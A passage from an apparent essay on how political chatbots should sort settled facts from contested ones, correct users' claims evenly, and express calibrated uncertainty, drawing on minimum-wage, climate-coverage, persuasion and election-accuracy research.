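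Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, dispute some of the most influential recent work, including a 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer that examined 138 increases in state minimum wages and found no overall loss of jobs. That study measured jobs as a share of the population. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that population tends to fall after an increase, which can hide a loss of jobs. For example, if a town with 600 jobs and 1,000 residents loses 12 jobs and 30 residents, the share with jobs rises from 60% to 60.6%. They also object that the study counted only jobs paying between $4 below and $5 above the new minimum. When they change these choices, they find significant job losses, and in related tests they find larger losses in restaurants.

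A chatbot should not treat either paper as neutral, because Dube and Zipperer helped write the 2019 study and Neumark has been publishing on the other side of the argument since the early 1990s. A median also gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. The chatbot should describe the evidence on jobs as unsettled, with most estimates between no loss and a modest one.

Judging a proposal for a $20 minimum wage also requires a forecast, because most of the evidence comes from smaller increases. California's $20 minimum for many fast-food workers is a closer comparison. A study led by Jeffrey Clemens estimated that fast-food employment there fell by 2.7%, according to an article in The Sling that criticizes the research. Even a reliable figure for one industry in a high-wage state would be a poor guide to the effects of a $20 minimum in Mississippi.

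The evidence on pay is much clearer. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, Dube compares the 30 states that raised their minimum wage with the 20 that kept the federal one. From 2013 to 2023–2025, average restaurant pay in the first group rose by about 7.7% relative to the second. Two other methods of comparison also showed clear gains.

The effect on poverty is harder to judge, because some low-paid workers live in comfortable households and some poor households have nobody in work. Families may also lose benefits as their pay rises. Employers usually pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices, but how much varies by industry.

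| Claim | Label | What the chatbot should give |
|---|---|---|
| Past increases raised the pay of low-wage workers who kept their jobs | Settled fact, though the size varies | One answer |
| Past increases cost jobs | Unsettled evidence | One account of the range and the reasons for it |
| An increase to $20 would cost jobs | Forecast | One range, wider where local wages are low |
| Increases reduce poverty | Unsettled evidence | One account, stating how it measures poverty |
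| Increases raise prices | Settled direction, unsettled size | One answer, with a range |
| A higher minimum is fairer | Value judgement | Several answers |

Better research cannot settle the last row. Even if everyone accepted the figure of −0.13, one person might support the increase because low-wage workers as a group would earn more, while another might oppose it because some workers would lose their jobs so that the rest could get a raise. A third might say that the government should not forbid a wage that two adults have agreed on. The word "raised" also leaves out people who want no minimum wage at all, and the chatbot should still include their position.

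### False balance and the opposite mistake

False balance has been studied most closely in newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, randomly sampled 636 stories about global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories they classified on the cause of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes explained it all. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, the approach closest to the state of the science. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and the remaining 6% presented only the human contribution.

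In 1988 and 1989, most of the newspapers' coverage emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced stories became dominant from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent sources, even though the scientific case was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters use balance as a substitute for checking claims they lack the time or expertise to assess.

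Their study also makes the opposite mistake of treating a dispute about values as though science had settled it. Their second measure, which covered what governments should do, found that 78% of 367 stories gave balanced attention to proposals ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. But choosing between mandatory and voluntary measures involves weighing costs, freedoms and duties to future generations, and climate scientists have no special authority over those. *Boykoff Revisited* makes this criticism and credits Max Boykoff with separating the two questions in 2008. Of the two figures, therefore, only the 53% is good evidence of false balance.

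Newspapers have since become more accurate about the causes of climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes, 90% were accurate, about 6% gave false balance and about 4% denied or played down the human role. The comparison with 2004 is loose, because the later sample included letters and editorials. Still, a designer who assumes that news sources always give false balance on climate science would be out of date.

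A chatbot should decide claim by claim, even within one answer, whether to balance opposing views, rather than drop balance from the whole subject. Scientists agree far more about what is causing global warming than about its effect on hurricanes, for example. Max Boykoff told Columbia Journalism Review's *Public Opinion and Climate* that balanced reporting "just needs to be used much more carefully".

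### Hard cases

**Expert consensus can change.** In the 1980s most economists thought that minimum wages cost some teenagers their jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez describe how research methods then changed. Early studies mostly tracked employment over time. In the early 1990s states began to set more varied minimums, so researchers could compare states that raised theirs with states that did not. Some of these studies found no job losses. A chatbot that correctly reported the consensus in 1985 would have been wrong to still report it in 2000. Designers should therefore date each label and review it when major new evidence appears. But to treat a consensus as open, a critic needs a specific reason to doubt it, such as a flaw in the data, and not just the fact that experts have been wrong before.

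**Experts can mix findings with values.** An economist might say, "The research shows we should raise the minimum wage." The chatbot should report the research estimate with its usual label and present the recommendation as one informed person's view. Values can also influence the findings. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accuse some researchers of mainly reporting versions of their analysis that tend not to show harm. A chatbot can't determine whether that accusation is true, but it can rely on the whole body of research rather than one prominent expert.

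**A question can be settled in one country and open in another.** A chatbot should still give the same factual answer in both. McAllister and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that US newspapers diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, while British newspapers did not. Law and public values do differ between countries, so a chatbot asked about hateful speech should accurately describe German law to a German and US law to an American. If either asks what the law ought to be, the chatbot should present the main arguments on both sides, including those their own country rejected.

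### The objection that sorting is political

Critics can object that this procedure only moves the politics to an earlier stage. Somebody chooses which claims to list, and a list that begins with lost jobs and rising prices gives a different impression from one that begins with pay. Somebody also decides how much evidence makes a claim "settled", and a standard that is too low or too high can hurt low-wage workers. They may lose work if a chatbot too readily accepts that a minimum-wage increase eliminates no jobs, or miss out on a raise if it demands near-certainty before reporting that an increase raises pay.

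The objection is correct that sorting claims takes judgement, but so does treating every disputed claim as open. That choice is no more neutral, because it helps whichever side has the weaker evidence. Stray (2025) similarly argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a system trained never to change anyone's mind might have to hide information or lie, because good evidence sometimes should change minds.

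Sorting claims openly also makes mistakes easier to find. A critic can argue that the evidence doesn't support a particular label, which is much easier than arguing from a general impression of bias. An assessor can also check whether the chatbot holds both sides to the same standard. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists uneven scrutiny as a form of political bias, in which a model demands caveats for one side's claims but accepts the other side's at face value. For the minimum wage, the assessor could compare how the chatbot labels "increases reduce employment" and "increases reduce poverty". If the evidence for the two is about equally strong and only one is labelled "settled", the designer has a specific inconsistency to fix.

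This reply won't satisfy someone who distrusts the universities and statistical agencies that produce the evidence. The chatbot can show that person how researchers reached a figure and what would prove it wrong, but it shouldn't change the label just because of that distrust.

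## Correcting unsupported claims

Users often include a claim in their question. Someone asking about the minimum wage might write, "California's $20 wage wiped out a quarter of its fast-food jobs. Should my state really copy it?" Whether to copy California depends partly on values, but the job-loss figure is factually wrong. If the chatbot doesn't correct it, the user will judge the policy by a loss far larger than the real one.

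### Four kinds of faulty claim

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the claim. Suppose people are arguing about a mayor's record on policing.

"The mayor cut the police budget" is false if the city's accounts show that the budget rose. The chatbot should say that the claim is wrong and give the figures.

The claim "The mayor cut the budget to please donors" is unsupported if nobody has produced evidence of the motive. The chatbot should say that it found no evidence, but it shouldn't call the claim false, because emails released later might support it.

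A user who says "The city has 900 officers" may be repeating an outdated number. If it was correct two years ago, the chatbot should give the current number and say when it changed, which shows the user why they remembered the old one.

"Police spending is up 10% under this mayor" can be true but misleading if prices rose by 15% over the same period. The chatbot should confirm the 10% and mention inflation. Designers need to limit this kind of correction, since almost every true statement leaves something out. A workable rule is to add a missing fact only when it would change the conclusion the speaker is drawing.

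### The steps, worked on two claims

The chatbot first restates the claim as the version closest to the user's words that could be true. For the fast-food claim, that is "California's $20 wage cost some fast-food jobs." This stops the chatbot from criticising careless wording while ignoring a reasonable point.

It then checks both versions, preferably against the original study or record. The 2.7% fall that Clemens's study estimated is about 27 jobs in every 1,000. A quarter would be roughly nine times as many. The reply should say plainly what is wrong, concede what is right, link to a source that the user can open, and return to the question:

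"California's $20 wage may well have reduced the number of fast-food jobs, but by far less than a quarter. A study led by the economist Jeffrey Clemens, linked here, estimated a fall of 2.7%, though it has critics. Whether your state should copy California depends partly on what its fast-food workers earn now, because a bigger raise puts more jobs at risk. It also depends on how you weigh higher pay for most of them against lost work for some."

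A supporter of the increase might write, "Every serious study shows that minimum wages don't cost jobs, so $20 is safe." The word "every" makes the first half false, and the second half is an unsupported forecast. The strongest accurate form is that many studies find little or no loss of jobs. The chatbot could reply:

"Many studies do find little or no job loss, but not all do. In a 2024 review by Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer, linked here, the typical published estimate was that a 10% raise for a group of workers cuts their employment by about 1.3%. Other economists, including David Neumark, find clearer losses. Most of this research covers smaller increases, so it can't show that $20 is safe. How much risk is acceptable depends on what the raise is worth to the workers who keep their jobs."

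An assessor can compare these two replies. In both, the chatbot concedes the user's reasonable point, plainly contradicts the exaggeration and gives a number. If it had told the first user "that's a myth" and the second "it's a bit more complicated", it would have treated similar exaggerations differently.

When a faulty claim barely matters to the request, one sentence at the end of the reply is enough to correct it. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to shorten a speech about school meals that gets a date wrong.

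### Whether corrections change minds

People often hold political beliefs for reasons other than evidence, which may limit what careful corrections can achieve. The strongest evidence that corrections can still achieve much comes from research on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost impossible to change with counterarguments.

In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over several rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, whereas earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had typically had modest effects.

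This could be because people deferred to a machine that seemed impartial, warmed to a patient listener, or were worn down by long replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two further experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 just before and after the conversation.

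| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary version, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| First | Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Chatbot told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | People warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
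| Second | Ordinary version | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot then relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which did little. The correction worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI more, but it still worked on people with low trust and on those who said the theory was very important to how they understood the world. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more between versions, so it could have missed smaller ones.

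These results support the plain style of correction in the worked replies. A chatbot needs evidence that answers the user's own reason for believing the claim. Instructions to persuade, a long conversation and a show of friendship aren't necessary, though courtesy may matter for other reasons.

Designers should still expect modest effects. After the ordinary conversation in the second experiment, average belief was 65.9, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory. Of those who initially believed it, 23% ended up on the doubting side of the scale, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something unrelated. The participants had also signed up for a study and written out their reasons, unlike most people who mention a statistic in passing.

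The evidence on how minimum wages affect jobs is also less decisive than the evidence against most conspiracy theories, so a good correction should move people less. If a user starts out certain that a $20 minimum wage would cost jobs and ends up fairly sure that it would cost some, they have responded sensibly to the evidence.

### Persuasive answers that are less accurate

Factual claims can also persuade when they are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

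Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both had a greater effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. They worked by drawing on models' ability to produce relevant information quickly. But where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

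In the studies by both Costello and Hackenburg, people responded to specific information, which a person has little chance of verifying in the middle of a conversation. The ordinary conversations in Costello and colleagues' first experiment contained about 26 factual claims each. Few users would check them all, so a false claim could persuade them without being noticed. Users also cannot rely on winning the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

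Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

A developer should therefore never train a chatbot to maximise how far users change their minds, even if the aim is to correct falsehoods. Such training would reward a false statistic as much as a true one if it persuaded users equally well. The training should instead score whether each claim is accurate and whether the source supports it. Short corrections also help, because they leave the developer and the user fewer claims to check. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to be brief, its replies were about half as long and contained a third fewer claims, with no measurable loss of effect.

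### How often the chatbot is wrong

A chatbot that corrects users should be more reliable than they are. Voting rules are a useful test of reliability because the right answer is usually on an official website.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and published the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers asked the products common questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or stated a fact incorrectly. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

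Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue asked the companies about the findings for NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer and web versions and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", which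 describes NPR's own attempt to get candidate recommendations better than ordinary questions about deadlines.

Other audits give very different error rates, mostly because they count different things. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, classed 29% of answers to general voting questions in English as flawed. More than half of those were incomplete or unclear, and the rest were evenly split between outdated and inaccurate. ISD judged that 12% of all answers could seriously mislead someone. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports 90% for questions about the midterms, but that figure includes answers with a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. A designer who wants to know how often a chatbot will wrongly correct a user should look for the rate of factual errors alone.

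NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, whose first page of results sometimes offered only false information on the subject. In Britain, about one in eight voters consulted chatbots around the 2024 election, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports little evidence that conversational AI makes people less informed. Chatbots can therefore be useful for correcting false claims on average but still be unsafe for particular questions, such as a registration deadline.

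To answer those questions correctly, the chatbot should draw directly on the official record. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that keeps a verified database (*Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms*, The News International, 2026). The chatbot should also link to the state's election website. States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI did so less than half the time.

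Mistakes matter most when users have no time left to discover them. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

### Sources that hide their politics

A user can open a link and still not learn who runs the site. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT began by saying that the Democrat, Sean McCann, had the most detailed plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looked like a local newspaper, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann, and NPR couldn't establish who ran it. McCann may have had the most detailed plan,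 but the Beacon was poor evidence for it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots for this problem. Its analysts published the results in Politico in September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the details. The analysts asked election questions connected with twelve partisan sites that resemble local news, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer described a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named.

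Each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited these sites in 17 of them (70.8%) and Grok in 7 (29.2%). Because NewsGuard chose questions connected with the sites, its results don't show how often chatbots cite them in answers to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, so it benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources. An answer that cites a partisan site can still be accurate.

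A single well-placed site can have as much influence as a whole network. The Ballot Brief is an AI-built election site controlled by one person. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

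Hostile questions can also change which sources a chatbot cites. Innovating for the Public Good found that when questions were about attacks on candidates, reference works such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. That could be an improvement if the local news is real reporting, but imitations like the Beacon could also be cited. All the candidates attacked in those questions were Democrats, so the test doesn't show whether the sources change the same way for Republicans.

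A correction should therefore rest on the original record where there is one, such as a vote tally, a court ruling or the study itself. If the chatbot has to use a partisan source, it should say who runs the site, or that nobody seems to know. It should also check whether several pages repeat the same source before treating them as independent confirmation. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the lookalike sites, so developers can do something about them.

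### Equal standards and unequal corrections

Even a chatbot with perfect sources might correct one party's supporters more often than the other's. Suppose that Party A's supporters make 100 claims, of which 40 are false, and Party B's supporters make 100, of which 20 are false. A chatbot that corrects 90% of each side's false claims will correct A's supporters 36 times and B's 18 times. To make the totals equal, it would have to leave 22 of A's 40 false claims uncorrected or start disputing true claims from B's supporters. Leaving the false claims uncorrected is close to false balance, and disputing true ones misinforms people outright.

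Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). After the 2020 US election, Twitter suspended far more of Donald Trump's supporters than of Joe Biden's. The gap looked like bias, but a rule that ignored politics could also have produced a gap, because Trump's supporters had shared many more links to low-quality news sites.

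Many conservatives would object that the people who rate news sites are biased. If professional fact-checkers lean left, they may judge conservative outlets more harshly, and a chatbot that learned from their ratings would make the same error while appearing neutral.

Researchers have answered this by using different raters. Mosleh and colleagues found the same pattern when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the news sites, and even when only Republicans did. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, a system in which users of X add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the posts that notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats, though Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented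 on X.

This is a good reply to the charge that left-leaning judges create the whole gap. It is a weaker reply to concerns about which claims people choose to judge, because volunteers decide which posts deserve a note. Posts on X may also differ from the claims people type to a chatbot.

The findings don't justify treating a claim as suspect because a conservative made it. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people who followed politicians and other public figures with poor fact-checking records shared news from lower-quality outlets, even after controlling for ideology. So a user's politics is a poor substitute for checking the claim. The imbalance can also change direction with the subject and the year. A chatbot built to expect misinformation mainly from the right would have been wrong in NewsGuard's audit, where left-leaning lookalike sites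 appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard linked this gap to the progressive networks publishing more.

An assessor should compare, for each side, the share of false claims that the chatbot corrects and the share of true claims that it wrongly disputes. Very unequal totals are acceptable if these rates are equal. The assessor should count misleading but true claims separately, because deciding whether to add context leaves the most room for bias. A chatbot that mentions inflation when a Democrat boasts about spending, but not when a Republican does, may still score perfectly on false claims.

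The test claims also have to be equally wrong. "A quarter of fast-food jobs" and "every serious study" may not be a fair pair, because one exaggerates a number and the other a consensus, and the chatbot may be better at catching numbers. Before the test, a panel with equal numbers from each party could rate how far each claim departs from the evidence. The assessor could then drop any pair on which the two parties' panelists disagree.

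## Showing how uncertain an answer is

A chatbot that replaces "a quarter of fast-food jobs" with "2.7%" has corrected an exaggeration, but the new figure is an estimate that could also be wrong. The user needs to know how far to rely on it. Giving the number alone encourages too much trust. Hedging, which means adding qualifications such as "may" or "some argue" regardless of the evidence, can make a sound estimate look worthless.

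### What can be uncertain

Suppose a user asks whether their city should make its buses free. Several parts of the answer are uncertain, for different reasons.

The city measures how many people ride the buses now. If it counts passengers on only a sample of routes, its total has a margin of error.

To estimate how much free travel raised ridership in other cities, researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of fuel prices, which may have gone up in the same year.

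A forecast of next year's ridership includes all the uncertainty about the causal effect and about other things, such as whether the city will run enough buses.

The chatbot's own knowledge can also be wrong. It may have learned an old fare or confused two studies. Researchers may still know the answer, so the chatbot should look it up instead of telling the user that experts disagree.

Finally, someone has to decide how much weight to give competing values, such as easier travel for poor residents and lower taxes.

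More data can reduce the doubt about ridership, past effects, forecasts and the chatbot's memory, but it may not help settle how much weight each value should get, as with fairness in the minimum wage question. Delacroix's *Designing with Uncertainty* proposes calling the first kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information or better methods could in principle fill. The second kind is hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. For example, one resident sees free buses as a public service like a library, another sees them as a subsidy that drivers pay for, and a passenger count won't show which of them is right.

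The two kinds can still affect each other. If a study found that most new passengers used to walk rather than drive, a resident who supported free buses to reduce traffic might come to oppose them without changing their values. The chatbot should therefore report the facts relevant to each value before treating any remaining disagreement as one about values.

Percentages suit only epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts. A chatbot that says it is "70% confident that buses should be free" is giving odds on a claim that no later event could prove true or false.

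### Ways to show it

| Format | Example | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Ridership will probably rise" | Quick answers where the exact odds don't matter | Readers attach different odds to the same word |
| A number | "There is an 80% chance that ridership will rise" | Forecasts and claims that someone can check | It can look more precise than it is |
| A range | "Ridership would rise by 10% to 40%" | Measurements and the size of effects | People quote whichever end suits them |
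| A named reason for doubt | "Most of the studies come from small towns" | Causal effects | It makes the answer longer |
| What would change the answer | "If the city can't add buses, expect a smaller rise" | Forecasts and advice | It is empty if it only mentions "new evidence" |
| Several answers side by side | One answer that puts access first and one that puts cost first | Value judgements | It can make a settled fact look open |

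A chatbot that gives a range also needs to state how likely the true figure is to fall within it. "Between 10% and 40%" could mean that the figure is almost certainly in that range or only that it probably is.

Delacroix recommends a version of the side-by-side format called an ensemble interface. It shows answers from several models trained on different data, without averaging them, so that the user can see the value choices behind each answer. This suits a class or a citizens' assembly that has time to compare them. But models that learned from much the same web pages may agree for that reason alone, and when they differ on a fact, one of them may simply be wrong. Delacroix also argues that there is no single correct way to express ethical uncertainty and that communities should be able to adjust how their systems do it, but a general-purpose chatbot still needs a default.

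Words work better when they have fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses this scale in its reports:

| Term | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
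| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from how likely it is. The confidence rating runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A chatbot could make the same distinction. "A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads" and "The bill has a 50% chance of passing" give the same odds, but the evidence for the claim about the coin is much better.

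Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's probability terms (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. A chatbot that borrows the scale should therefore include the numbers, as in "very likely (at least 90%)".

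### Calibration

A chatbot's stated confidence is useful only if its record supports it. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of its claims that prove true. If a chatbot makes ten claims at 80% confidence and six are true, its confidence was 20 percentage points too high.

The Brier score combines such errors into one number. Each claim has a stated probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all the claims, and lower is better.

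- Each of the six true claims adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which makes 0.24.
- Each of the four false claims adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which makes 2.56.
- The total is 2.80, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.28.

If the chatbot had said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is still better than the score for its confident answers. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each claim. Scoring models this way therefore doesn't reward them for overstating or understating their confidence.

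A chatbot needs more than good calibration. If six of ten claims are true and it gives all ten a 60% probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell the true claims from the false ones. If it instead gave the true claims 90% and the false ones 10%, its Brier score would be 0.01.

Ten claims are also too few to judge a chatbot. Even if 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, about 12% of batches of ten such claims would contain six or fewer true ones. An assessor needs hundreds of claims, including enough at each level of confidence.

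### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic, reading and other tasks. On average, their stated confidence was 88% and they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, models estimated the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and then the chance that this estimate was within a certain number of years. For estimates within one year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For estimates within 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than accuracy did.

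A political chatbot that follows this pattern will be too cautious about who won an election, which is easy to establish, and too sure about what a new tax would do.

Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and honestly stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest, so a designer can't assume that an update improves calibration.

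None of those questions was political. Peters and colleagues did score models for appropriate confidence on German party positions, but they supplied the passages the models answered from. Fact-checking is closer to what users ask. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that models were systematically overconfident when they stated their confidence. On a set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence and its accuracy was 23.5 points. The gap fell to 12.9 when the researchers estimated confidence from the model's internal probabilities and the consistency of its reasoning.

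On climate science, web search made the largest difference. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which models had to predict the confidence rating that experts had given to climate statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time from memory and 89.3% with web search. The search may have found the original report, but a chatbot should look up that report when someone asks how sure climate scientists are.

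Confident wording is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty were wrong. The error rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, so a chatbot that passes a test in English still needs testing in every other language it serves.

Models may be overconfident partly because they rate an answer as more likely to be right when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports cases in which a model gave a wrong answer almost no chance of being right when the user had proposed it, but up to 60% when the model had. This is a particular risk when a chatbot corrects someone, because it compares its own claim with the user's. A developer could have a second copy of the model rate both claims without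 being told who made them.

A model's internal activity may also indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern in this activity that tracks accuracy well, and a separate, almost unrelated pattern that governs stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the accuracy pattern, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so it is an option for developers but not for a business that rents the model.

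### What readers make of it

Many communicators fear that admitting doubt will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 people. The topics included immigration and global warming, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust. This is the most relevant study of its kind for political chatbots, although participants read news-style text rather than talking to a machine.

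Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied hedges by a language model in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some using an AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

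Hedges don't always help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Hedges can help people only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise they lower trust in right and wrong answers alike.

The results also suggest that the wording should depend on the source of the doubt. "I'm not sure" is the natural way to warn that the chatbot may have its facts wrong. If researchers disagree, the chatbot should say that the research is uncertain and explain why, because "I'm not sure" would wrongly imply that a better-informed source could settle the matter.

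Confidence labels seem to have little effect on how people judge a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label ("high" or "low"), a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), sources, or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot at first, but it disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

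One reason may be that users are unsure what the label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some thought a percentage gave the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Most still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

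A chatbot should attach any confidence figure to a specific claim. "85% confident" at the bottom of an answer about a housing bill could refer to the bill's contents, its effects or its chances in the legislature. "The bill has about an 85% chance of passing, because its sponsors already have 54 of the 60 votes they need" is much harder to misread, and the user can check the reason.

### The budget office's estimate of job losses

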